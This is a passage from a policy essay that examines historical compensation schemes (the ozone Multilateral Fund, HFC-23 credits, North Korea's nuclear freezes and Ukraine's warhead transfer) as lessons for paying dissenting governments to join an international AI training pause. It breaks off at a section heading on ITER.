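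The fund's usual penalty for excess use, withholding money, would have been hard to apply because the committee had already paid for the CFC phase-out. The committee still had some influence because China was receiving other grants to phase out HCFCs. TEAP expects the last stage of China's plan for HCFC production alone to need about 47 million dollars between 2027 and 2032. But a government with China's income probably worried more about bad publicity than about losing such sums.

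The Chinese government seems to have lost control of small firms that wanted a cheaper material, and there is no reason to think that it resumed production to obtain another grant. It acted fairly quickly once other countries had proof. A government in an AI pause might similarly keep its promise while one of its companies broke it. Payments should therefore depend on whether anyone in the country breaks the pause, so that the government has a reason to supervise its firms.

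The audits missed the illegal factories because auditors mostly examine records, which illegal factories do not keep honestly. Scientists caught them because CFC-11 drifts across borders and stays in the air for decades. A secret training run leaves no such trace abroad and could end before inspectors had enough evidence to complain. Emissions rose for about five years before scientists reported the problem, a delay that would be far too long for AI.

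Eight years after the CFC-11 discovery, the parties still have not closed all the gaps in their monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat reported that at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, they discussed new measuring stations in regions with few of them but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. Possible hosts worried about legal liability and control of their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The parties also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade, even though they trust one another much more than the United States and China do over AI.

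### Whether the payers keep paying

Rich countries have refilled the fund every three years since 1991. They divide the cost largely according to their contributions to the UN, so they do not have to renegotiate each country's share each time. The United States was to pay 22 per cent of new contributions from 2024 to 2026, Japan 13.6 per cent and Germany 10.4 per cent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. The American share came to 38.5 million dollars a year.

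The totals below are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. TEAP lists them up to 2026, and the figures for the latest period come from the Ozone Secretariat.

| Period | New contributions | Carried over, with interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
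| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 439.4 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

Funding was steady for three decades. New contributions never fell below 400 million dollars in any of these periods, even just after the 2008 financial crisis. Almost half of the record budget for 2024 to 2026 was unspent money or interest rather than new contributions. In Kigali the parties then cut new contributions by almost a third, to the lowest level since the fund's first three years. If its share stayed the same, the United States would pay about 26 million dollars a year.

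TEAP estimated in May that developing countries would need between 1.282 and 1.755 billion dollars for 2027 to 2029. It later lowered this to between 1.230 and 1.692 billion, as allAfrica reported during the negotiations. The agreed budget covers between 41 and 57 per cent of the revised estimate. According to EcoPortal, many delegates said the budget did not reflect real and growing needs. EIA had recommended only about 965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). So even a group that campaigns for the treaty did not expect the payers to meet the full estimate.

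The Ozone Secretariat does not explain the cut in its account of the meeting. It says that the parties agreed after intensive negotiations, that the package ensures adequate support, and that it "addresses the efficient use of unspent funds". The mention of unspent funds suggests that contributors were reluctant to add much money while the fund still had some. They had a reasonable case, because the parties had asked the executive committee in 2023 to commit the whole budget by the end of 2026 as far as possible, and there were still 335 million dollars to carry over.

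Tight public finances must also have played a part. EIA's *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition* (2026) mentioned fiscal pressures in July, and before the deal allAfrica reported worries that strained budgets would make a large package difficult. Neither source shows how much budget pressure influenced the final figure.

Some contributors also questioned the estimate itself. At the July meeting that Sollberger and colleagues describe, TEAP told the United States that it had calculated the required cuts from each country's official baseline rather than its actual use. The difference is large for HFCs because the baseline includes an allowance based on past use of HCFCs. China and India already produce considerably less than their first targets allow, and TEAP assumed that they would need no investment in HFC production before 2030. Japan doubted TEAP's assumption that all the developing countries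 still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it by 2029, and TEAP conceded that this was optimistic.

Progress on HFCs gives the payers another argument. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and production and use began to fall in developing countries in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The fund had by then approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for a total of only $174.5 million.

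Even so, the new budget leaves little for HFCs. On TEAP's May figures, finishing the HCFC phase-out would take between 451 and 573 million dollars, and the fund's running costs and support for national offices another 129 million. Paying for all of this in full would leave at most 115 million dollars for HFCs, which need an estimated 702 million or more. The fund could postpone some of the spending, but TEAP already expects it to need over a billion dollars for 2030 to 2032. The payers may have saved money mainly by leaving a larger bill for the 2029 negotiations.

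Supporters of a joint AI project would have to pay far more. In the earlier five-member example, they pay the dissenters 20 billion dollars for a year's pause, over 100 times what rich countries were due to contribute to the ozone fund each year from 2024 to 2026. Governments cut the fund even though it had helped phase out almost all ozone-depleting substances and cost the largest contributor less than 40 million dollars a year. If supporters of an AI pause became less willing to pay as quickly as the price rose, the dissenters would have a good reason to leave, unrelated to holding out for more money.

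Developing countries can now decide whether the budget is too small for them to keep complying. If they decide it is, the clause that India obtained in 1990 lets them notify the other parties and temporarily protects them from proceedings. The gap between the budget and TEAP's estimate would help their case.

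## HFC-23 credits: paying factories to destroy a waste gas

The Multilateral Fund pays factories roughly what it costs them to give up a chemical. HFC-23 credits paid some of the same industry for the damage avoided by destroying a waste gas. That damage was worth far more than the cost of preventing it, and several factories seem to have produced extra gas to be paid for destroying it.

HFC-23 is a greenhouse gas that factories produce unintentionally when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

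Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. The protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let them exceed these limits by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that a project had kept out of the atmosphere. If a factory made extra gas just to destroy it, the buyer of the credits could still emit more, with no real reduction to offset the increase.

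### Why the waste was worth more than the refrigerant

Michael Wara, a legal scholar, calculated the incentive in *The CDM* (2008). A factory typically produced about 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 cost about 2,950 euros and earned 11,700 credits, worth 117,000 euros at 10 euros each. For each kilogram of refrigerant, the factory therefore received 3.51 euros in credits and spent 0.09 euros on destroying the waste. The refrigerant sold for about 1.60 euros a kilogram. A factory could have profited without selling any of it, as long as it cost less than 3.42 euros a kilogram to produce.

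China taxed this credit income at 65 per cent, which left its factories with about 1.14 euros per kilogram of refrigerant. Wara calculated that a credit price above 15 euros would again make it worthwhile to produce refrigerant just for the credits. Prices passed 24 euros in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016).

The nineteen plants that joined made nearly all the developing world's HCFC-22 in 2005. They expected about 82 million credits a year, which would have cost buyers some 820 million euros at 10 euros each. Wara cites an estimate that destroying all the HFC-23 in developing countries would have cost only 31 million dollars a year. The major producers in rich countries were already destroying their HFC-23 voluntarily.

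### What the factories did

The CDM's executive board saw the danger early and wrote limits into AM0001, its rules for HFC-23. Only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 qualified. Each plant could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level in that period. The board also capped the waste rate, the ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22, at 3 per cent or the plant's lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower.

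Wara suspected that plants had raised both their output and their waste rates before they joined. Their HCFC-22 output grew by 50 per cent from 2002 to 2004, when analysts had expected 33 per cent. Some plants could switch between several chemicals, so they could easily have made more HCFC-22 once they expected credits for it. But Wara called this evidence circumstantial, because demand for the refrigerant might also have grown. He also noted that the plants' reported waste rates averaged 2.99 per cent, almost exactly the limit, while a DuPont plant in the United States had achieved 1.3 per cent. A later count put the average at 3.15 per cent, with rates from 1.64 to 5.44 per cent, so the match with the limit may mean little.

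The plants' behaviour after they joined the scheme looks more deliberate. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (then called CDM Watch), analysed 163 monitoring reports from 17 plants. Eleven plants kept their waste rate at or just above the level that earned the most credits. Most plants' rates had varied much more before they joined, so the rates are unlikely to have settled there by chance.

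Two plants reached their yearly output limit so early that they couldn't earn credits for a whole monitoring period, and both then produced much less HFC-23 per tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22. At one, HFC-23 averaged 1.1 per cent of HCFC-22 output for five months while the plant made its usual amount of refrigerant, so a slowdown doesn't explain the drop. A third plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit, then cut back or shut down. It started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year.

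*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also concluded that the mechanism's rules largely determined how much HCFC-22 the plants made. But it used data from the same group of projects, so it is not independent confirmation.

The CDM Methodologies Panel, which advised the mechanism, was more cautious. In its *Note on AM0001* (2010), it counted twelve plants that stopped production on reaching the output limit, but six others that carried on without credits. It noted that waste rates also depend on how hard a plant runs and on the age of its catalyst. Credited plants might also have taken sales from newer factories instead of adding to the world's supply of refrigerant. But the newer factories probably had lower waste rates, so this would still have increased the amount of HFC-23.

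The credits may have done little net harm to the climate, although buyers paid many times what the destruction cost. Carbon Pulse reported on a study of 12 projects in China and Mexico by Resources for the Future, an American research group. The study found that the mechanism gave some plants too many credits, but that others destroyed almost as much gas without receiving any, because refrigerant output kept growing while the limits stayed at their early-2000s level.

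### Russian plants without the limits

Russia provided a better test, because its plants operated first with the limits and then without them. Russian projects earned credits under Joint Implementation, a similar mechanism for countries with their own emissions caps. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) examined three projects at two sites. Both sites destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, an even stronger greenhouse gas.

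Two of the projects originally used the CDM's limits. In June 2011 they adopted new monitoring plans without the limits and applied them retroactively from January 2010. In the same quarter, the plants' output of both waste gases jumped to record levels, and it stayed high. Production of their main products rose little, but they generated much more waste per tonne. The third project never had limits, and its waste also rose once it could earn credits.

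Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the projects received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued for the periods without limits. The researchers had only a few plants to study, but the timing makes it unlikely that demand or ageing equipment caused the increase.

Auditors did not prevent this. One firm confirmed that the sites had destroyed some HFC-23 before the projects began, and a second firm later confirmed that they had destroyed none. The second firm also accepted reports that a plant had burned more HFC-23 than it had produced.

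The Russian government had little reason to intervene either. It had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for every credit that its projects sold, including false ones, but it had more allowances than it would ever need. The Kyoto negotiators had given Russia a generous allowance to persuade it to join, as Wara notes, and its emissions had fallen with its economy after the Soviet Union broke up.

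### When Europe stopped buying

European companies and governments had bought over 80 per cent of CDM credits. In June 2011 the European Commission banned HFC-23 credits from the EU's carbon market starting in 2013, though older credits could be used for a few more months (*Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011*). The Commission objected that high returns encouraged plants to make as much HCFC-22 as the rules would credit. Meanwhile, European governments were contributing to the Multilateral Fund so that developing countries would stop making HCFC-22.

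The EU's plans had already caused a dispute. In December 2010, Carbon Market Watch's *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* accused China of threatening to release the gas unless rich countries kept paying close to 100 times the cost of destroying it. In November 2011, Xie Fei, an official at the fund that received China's share of the credit income, said that without credit trading the big producers would "stop incinerating the gases". EIA's *China threat to vent super greenhouse gases in bid to extort billions* called this blackmail. In *Struggle over "super" greenhouse gas*, Xie told Meng that he had only passed on what the companies had told him.

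The companies had a point about competition, because a factory that paid to destroy the waste gas would have been at a disadvantage against one that released it. On Wara's figures, destruction cost almost 6 per cent of the refrigerant's price. But there was money in China to pay for it. EIA's Clare Perry replied that China's 256 million credits were worth more than 1.6 billion euros even at that month's record low price, and that destroying the gas had cost about 43.5 million.

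The Chinese government could have removed the disadvantage by requiring every factory to destroy its HFC-23. But the CDM paid factories only for destruction that domestic law did not require, so such a law would have ended their credit income and the government's share of it. EIA's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue* counted seven or eight Chinese factories that were ineligible for credits and still releasing the gas.

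Other carbon markets followed the EU, and the market for HFC-23 credits collapsed, according to EIA's *Explosion of HFC-23 super greenhouse gases is expected*. The factories then had little financial reason to run their incinerators. Shishlov and Bellassen (2014), in *Moving from the CDM to "various approaches"*, suggested that a fund under the Montreal Protocol could pay for the destruction at less than $0.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Öko-Institut's *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects* concluded that regulation or emissions trading would work best in the long term.

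Governments eventually both subsidized the destruction of HFC-23 and required it by law. China announced subsidies in 2015 that ran until 2019, and India ordered its manufacturers in 2016 to destroy the gas at their own expense. From 2020, the Kigali Amendment required its parties to destroy the gas as far as practicable.

Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that the Chinese and Indian measures should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Atmospheric measurements instead showed record emissions of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. It is probable that some of the reported destruction had not happened, or that factories were making HCFC-22 without reporting it. The measurements can't show whether the factories would have emitted less if they had still been earning credits.

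The Montreal Protocol's parties have still not explained the gap. According to Sollberger and colleagues, the parties decided in 2024 to monitor HFC-23 in the atmosphere and look for its sources, and in 2025 they asked for further analysis. KT Press (2026) reported that the gap was still a concern when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is an estimate of what a party would have done without payment. If a party is paid more for each unit of harm it avoids than avoiding it costs, the party gains by raising its baseline, and the easiest way to do that is to become capable of more harm.

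An AI project could easily make this mistake. Suppose it paid a dissenter 2 dollars for every hour that an H100 chip stood idle. At the 2025 price of about 31,000 dollars, a chip would earn back its cost in less than two years without ever running. The dissenter would then have a strong reason to buy more chips, and each purchase would make the dissenter more dangerous if it later broke the pause. This would be worse than the HFC-23 problem, because the factories at least destroyed the extra waste they produced, while the dissenter would still have the chips.

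The output and waste limits reduced the problem but did not end it. Russian plants produced more waste when the limits disappeared, which suggests that the limits had been restraining them. But each plant's limits were based on its own history, including years when managers could already expect credits. Plants also had a reason to keep old equipment running, because a replacement would not have qualified. An AI project that copied the Multilateral Fund's cut-off dates would have to set them before anyone proposed compensation.

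Credit limits work better when they are based on a common benchmark than on each plant's own history. The CDM board suspended its HFC-23 rules in 2010, and its advisers then proposed crediting waste only up to 1 or 1.4 per cent of refrigerant output, according to CDM Watch (2011). At 1 per cent and 10 euros a credit, a plant would have earned 1.17 euros in credits per kilogram of refrigerant instead of 3.51. It could not have earned more by producing more waste, but it could still have earned more by making more refrigerant, up to its output limit. The board later adopted stricter rules, but credit prices had fallen so low by then that the rules were barely tested.

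Paying only the incremental cost, as the Multilateral Fund does, would also have removed the profit from making extra refrigerant. A factory that received 2,950 euros for destroying a tonne of HFC-23 would have had no reason to make another tonne.

Excluding new capacity from payment creates another problem, as the uncredited Chinese plants showed. According to the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001*, the CDM board considered allowing a higher waste rate, for example 1.2 per cent instead of 1, for companies that also burned the HFC-23 from their uncredited production lines. A joint AI project could likewise pay for a government's older chips only if its newer ones also stopped training. It should also keep paying governments that write the pause into law, or they will have the same reason as China to delay legislating.

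## Nuclear programmes: North Korea's freeze and Ukraine's surrender of warheads

The HFC-23 factories could release their waste gas again as soon as the money stopped. North Korea could likewise restart its production of plutonium, a material for nuclear weapons, which it agreed to freeze in 1994 in return for yearly shipments of oil and eventually two power reactors. In the same year Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia, a step it could not undo, in return for reactor fuel, debt relief and promises that other governments would respect its borders.

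Ukraine gave up the warheads and never tried to get them back, but Russia later invaded it. North Korea restarted its programme, collected oil for a second freeze and now has nuclear weapons.

### What North Korea froze

North Korea's reactors were a type that can make weapons-grade plutonium while generating electricity, as the Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055* explains. The country built them without declaring them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and American satellites spotted the construction in the 1980s.

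On 21 October 1994, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut its one working reactor, which could generate 5 megawatts of electricity, and stopped building two larger ones of 50 and 200 megawatts. It also froze a partly finished plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, according to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), which the United States, South Korea and Japan set up to deliver what North Korea was promised in return.

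In return, North Korea was to get 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that, until the first of two new light-water reactors was ready. Light-water reactors are less useful for making weapons material. The two would have a combined capacity of 2,000 megawatts (Congressional Research Service, 2002), almost eight times what the three frozen reactors could have generated if North Korea had finished them.

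The two governments planned the exchange in stages. The freeze and the oil came first, with IAEA inspectors at the main site, Yongbyon, to confirm that the reactor stayed shut. Once a significant part of the new reactors was built, but before their key nuclear components arrived, North Korea had to let inspectors account for all its nuclear material. It would dismantle the old reactors only after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. Until the later stages, North Korea kept its engineers, its plants and about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs.

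Critics thought the terms too generous, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Nuclear Deal with Pyongyang* called the pact "front loaded" in North Korea's favour. This was fair about the oil, but the reactors were worth far more and came last. To get them, North Korea had to rely on a letter from the American president. Clinton (1994), in *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework*, promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the financing and construction. But only Congress could approve American funding, and Republicans hostile to the deal won control of it less than three weeks after the signing.

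### Who paid, and how late

The reactors were expected to cost 4.6 billion dollars. South Korea agreed to pay 70 per cent, Japan 1 billion dollars and the European Union 75 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro), while the United States promised to find money for the oil, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Japan would cover 30 per cent of the cost for two years and 22 per cent after that, leaving a gap that other countries were expected to fill. When the two years ended, KEDO was short of money until some of those countries contributed, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

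The figures below add up contributions from KEDO's annual report, as Wikipedia's *KEDO funding* lists them.

| Period | Given for oil | Given for the reactors | Share of the reactor budget received by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | $171 million | $54 million | 1% |
| 2000–2002 | $223 million | $1,052 million | 24% |
| 2003 | none | $355 million | 32% |

The target date for finishing the reactors was 2003. Five years after the signing, KEDO had received about 1 per cent of their expected cost, and builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

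North Korea caused some of the delay itself. In April 1995 it broke off talks because it would not accept a South Korean role in the project, although South Korea was to pay most of the cost. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement* reported this in a review of the first six months. It accused North Korea of diverting American oil to military use but acknowledged that the country had kept the freeze.

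The oil also arrived irregularly. Because the Americans had promised a quantity of oil rather than a sum of money, the payers bore the risk of rising prices. Governments gave KEDO 25 million dollars for 500,000 tons in 1996 and 88 million for the same amount in 2002. A compute credit stated in processor hours would probably carry the opposite risk, because computing tends to get cheaper. Each year the credit would cost the project less and be worth less to the dissenting government.

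### The secret enrichment programme

In the mid- or late 1990s, North Korea secretly began trying to enrich uranium, the main alternative to plutonium for making a bomb. Inspectors were monitoring the frozen plutonium sites but had no access to the enrichment work. Joel Wit, who coordinated the Agreed Framework at the State Department until 2000, said that the United States had known about the cheating since 1998, according to Wikipedia's *Agreed Framework*. The United States kept sending oil for another four years, presumably because it thought the plutonium freeze was still worth having.

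In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea and said it admitted to the programme, which it later denied. KEDO stopped the oil in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and restarted its reactor soon after.

Each side blamed the other. The Americans argued that North Korea had taken the oil and cheated, since the Agreed Framework bound it to an earlier promise to South Korea not to enrich uranium. North Korea replied that the reactors were years late, and that Washington had failed to normalise relations as promised and had then cut off the oil.

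KEDO's accounts support North Korea's complaint about the reactors. But North Korea seems to have started enriching uranium well before the reactors' 2003 target date, which looks more like insurance against a broken promise than retaliation for one. It may instead have planned to take the payments and build a bomb by another route.

The eight-year freeze prevented North Korea from making nearly 50 kilograms of plutonium in its small reactor, which by the usual estimate can make about 6 kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb. KEDO received some 395 million dollars for oil in that time, or about 50 million a year. The two larger, unfinished reactors would have added 300 kilograms of plutonium a year if they had produced it in proportion to their power, though nobody knows when North Korea would have finished them. They decayed during the freeze and were never completed, so although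 the freeze was reversible, its effect on these reactors was permanent.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours such agreements, concludes that the deal held back North Korea's nuclear ambitions for almost a decade, and that the country's programme would almost certainly be larger without it. This is probably right, but the used fuel rods were still in the country when the deal collapsed. North Korea extracted their plutonium in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Paying earlier for the rods to be removed might have improved security more than supplying oil for several years did.

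The payers were also slow to stop funding the reactors. North Korea wanted them before it opened its programme to inspection, and the United States refused. The United States then took almost two years to persuade its partners to end the project, with South Korea the last to agree, according to the Southeast Missourian's *U.S., partners agree to end North Korean light-water reactor project*. KEDO ended it on 31 May 2006, blamed North Korea for failing to do its part, and demanded compensation for the cost. Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal* called compensation "a dim prospect".

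### A second freeze, in 2007

The next year, in talks with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia, North Korea agreed to freeze and disable the plutonium facilities at Yongbyon in return for more oil. In June 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. By December 2008 the Americans had delivered all 200,000 tons of oil they had promised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assistance to North Korea* (2009). ReliefWeb put the cost at 146 million dollars. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2009) noted that China and South Korea appeared to adjust their deliveries to North Korea's progress in disabling the site.

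On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket that used ballistic missile technology. After the UN Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea left the talks, restarted its facilities and ordered the inspectors out. It tested a second nuclear bomb in May.

The immediate dispute behind this collapse was over a rocket, which North Korea had not been paid in oil to give up. Late American oil shipments cannot explain the collapse, although Japan had withheld its share and the parties were also arguing about verification. An AI pause could end in the same way if its members quarrelled over something outside it, such as export controls or a military exercise. Matching each oil shipment to progress did at least limit the payers' losses. In the first deal, KEDO had spent much of its money on two reactors that were never used.

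### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. It also had about 2,500 smaller tactical warheads, which Russia removed in the first half of 1992. These figures come from *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history by a former American ambassador to Ukraine.

Ukraine could guard these weapons but perhaps not use them. American officials understood that a missile launch needed orders from both the Russian and the Ukrainian presidents, though they thought Ukraine might be technically able to bypass this requirement. Russian officers had removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage. Many of the missiles were nearing the end of their service life, and Ukraine, with its economy collapsing, could hardly have afforded to replace them.

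Ukraine announced in 1990 that it intended to have no nuclear weapons, then asked for compensation before giving them up, so it looks partly like a strategic holdout. But destroying the missiles would be expensive, and the highly enriched uranium in the warheads was valuable because it could be diluted into reactor fuel. Many Ukrainians also feared Russia. Pifer thinks the Americans may have raised the weapons' value as a bargaining chip by discussing little else for two years.

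American officials said President Leonid Kravchuk had twice agreed to similar measures and then gone back on them, according to Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament*. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament ratified an arms treaty on conditions that would have eliminated only 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads.

Two months later, the Ukrainian, Russian and American presidents signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994). Under it, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads within ten months, and Russia would send Ukraine fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in the same period. Ukrainian observers could watch the Russians dismantle the warheads. Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of money, so the United States advanced it $60 million against a uranium purchase the two countries had already agreed on.

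The presidents instead made two promises in private letters. Kravchuk promised to hand over every warhead by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want his parliament to see. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, promised compensation for the tactical warheads that had already left Ukraine. The two governments soon agreed to write off between 400 and 520 million dollars of Ukraine's debts, or between 160,000 and 208,000 dollars a warhead. This cost Russia little, because Ukraine owed it up to 2 billion dollars for gas and had little chance of paying.

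Most of these payments arrived, in contrast to the promises about Ukraine's security.

| Promised to Ukraine | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fuel equivalent to the uranium in the strategic warheads, less processing costs | Russia delivered it in stages from April 1994, with minor delays |
| Debt relief for the tactical warheads | A dispute in May 1996 nearly stopped the last transfers, but the two governments settled it |
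| At least $175 million from the United States for dismantling | American money helped destroy the missiles and bombers, and the last silo went in October 2001 |
| No economic coercion | Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013 |
| Respect for Ukraine's borders and no use of force | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022 |

The United States also went beyond its minimum. By March 1994 it had committed 177 million dollars for dismantling and intended to add 175 million, according to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994). The last warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996, a day before the private deadline.

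### Promises about security

Ukraine had asked for a treaty guaranteeing its security. The Americans refused because a treaty would have needed the Senate's approval. They also insisted on the English word "assurance", because "guarantee" could have implied a duty like the one they owed their NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so American officials stated for the negotiating record that the word was to be understood in the weaker sense. Public accounts have not always kept this distinction. Polskie Radio (2025), for example, called the promises "security guarantees" on their 31st anniversary.

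Ukraine received the assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994, when it joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States pledged to respect its independence and borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and not to use nuclear weapons against it except in narrow circumstances. They also pledged to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. All four countries agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

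The three governments had already made most of these promises to other countries or to Ukraine itself. None obliged Britain or the United States to defend Ukraine, and Russia could veto any Security Council action.

Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* observed that Ukraine had not invoked the memorandum by January 2014, even when Russia imposed the trade sanctions. When Ukraine asked for consultations that March, after Russian troops had moved into Crimea, the Russian foreign minister did not attend. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN in October 2014, 20 years after signing it, but by then registration could do little except make the breach more visible.

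### Whether payment encourages other programmes

James Baker, the American secretary of state in 1992, at first resisted giving Ukraine any assurances because other former Soviet republics might ask for them. Russia kept the debt relief out of the public text for the same reason.

The three presidents nevertheless announced that Kazakhstan and Belarus would also be compensated for their uranium. Both had already agreed to give up their weapons, so paying them too avoided punishing them for cooperating sooner. The payments could not encourage anyone else to acquire Soviet warheads, because none were left to inherit. The Multilateral Fund's cut-off dates had a similar effect.

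Payments to North Korea were riskier in this respect because a government can start a nuclear programme. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, found that several governments, including Italy, Pakistan, Libya and Iran, had bargained with nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly. In the 1960s Japan played up the possibility of building a bomb while trying to get Okinawa back from the United States. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that such cases would become more common.

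Japan's example came decades before anyone paid North Korea, so governments could have learned this without the Agreed Framework. Iran began its programme in the 1980s, also before the Agreed Framework. It kept an enrichment plant secret until 2002, whereas a government that mainly wanted an offer would have had some reason to publicise the plant. Neither case shows that a government started a programme in order to be paid, rather than finding a second use for one it already wanted. Only a few dozen states have ever built the plants needed to make weapons material, which is too few to rule out a small effect.

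Other governments would also have been unwise to count on similar treatment. *Rewarding North Korea* (Martin, 2002) attributes the choice of rewards partly to the unusual political and military situation on the Korean peninsula. A government elsewhere might have faced sanctions or an air strike instead.

There is a stronger case that the prospect of payment makes governments continue programmes they already have. Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, model deals to stop a nuclear programme and find that they are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a government that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep working.

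Suppose a government could accept 2 billion dollars to stop now, or spend 1 billion on five more years of work and then have a 70 per cent chance of a deal worth 6 billion. If we ignore sanctions and the risk of attack, continuing is worth 3.2 billion on average, so the government will turn down the 2 billion. The payers could raise their offer or try to convince the government that no better one will follow. Convincing it is difficult if everyone knows that a nearly finished bomb would frighten them into paying more.

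Volpe reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a government gains most from bargaining when it first becomes able to make weapons material. After that, its threat grows but its promise to stop becomes harder to believe, so it has to accept stricter inspections or dismantle more, which reduces its gain from the deal. He cites North Korea, which was more willing to promise to stop in 1994 than to disable its programme in 2007.

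The two arguments are compatible, because one concerns how much the payers must offer and the other how much the government must give up in return. Both are reasons for a joint AI project to make its offer early, before a dissenter has a model near the dangerous threshold. Strict inspection would also help, since it reduces what the dissenter could gain by waiting.

In Bas and Coe's model, a deal is possible only if the alternative is a costly conflict. A government that could finish its programme in peace would have less reason to sell it, and little to fear if it took the money and carried on. If the model is right, paying a dissenter will not hold an AI pause together unless the other members would act if the dissenter resumed training.

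### Keeping something to withhold

Ukraine could make others keep their word on the material payments until the very end of the transfers, although its experience is often told as a warning that a state that gives up its weapons cannot do this. Warheads and fuel moved in parallel, so each side could stop if the other did. When Russia and Ukraine quarrelled over the debt in May 1996, Ukraine still had warheads to withhold, and the two governments settled within weeks.

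The assurances could not work in this way because Russia would have to keep respecting the border every year after Ukraine had handed over its last warhead. It is less certain that keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine. It would first have had to gain full control of them and pay for their upkeep, probably under sanctions and with Russia threatening to intervene. Pifer, writing before the invasions, thought that the weapons would have offered little or no real benefit and that few people in the 1990s expected a major war. The invasions make that judgement look too confident, but they do not prove that Ukraine had a usable deterrent to give up.

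North Korea kept the means to restart its programme and used them as soon as the oil stopped. It did not get the two reactors, but the restart gave it plutonium, which it presumably valued more, and later another offer of oil. The reversible freeze protected North Korea better than it protected the payers, who had to keep paying or face the same programme again.

A joint AI project would also have to choose between a freeze and a surrender. A dissenter that leaves its data centres idle is in North Korea's position, while one that destroys its chips, or hands over a model and deletes its own copies, is closer to Ukraine's. A dissenter in Ukraine's position should insist on receiving money or equipment as it gives up each part. It should be much more reluctant to accept guaranteed access to future models in exchange, because the project would have to provide that access when the dissenter had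 nothing left to withhold, and escrow could cover only part of the loss.

Idle chips also lose value, much as North Korea's unfinished reactors decayed during the freeze. A long pause without new chips would gradually become harder to reverse. Supporters of the pause would welcome that, but the dissenting government would see its bargaining power shrink and might ask for replacement chips as part of its compensation.

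## Members with a veto: the ITER site and Hungary in the European Union

Unlike North Korea and Ukraine, a dissenting government in a joint AI project would have a vote in the organisation paying it. Governments have faced a partner in that position at least twice. In 2005 the European Union compensated Japan for giving up the site of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, and Japan is still in the project. In December 2023 the EU released about 10 billion euros to Hungary the day before a summit at which Hungary could veto help for Ukraine. Hungary let one decision through and blocked another within hours.

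### The dispute over ITER

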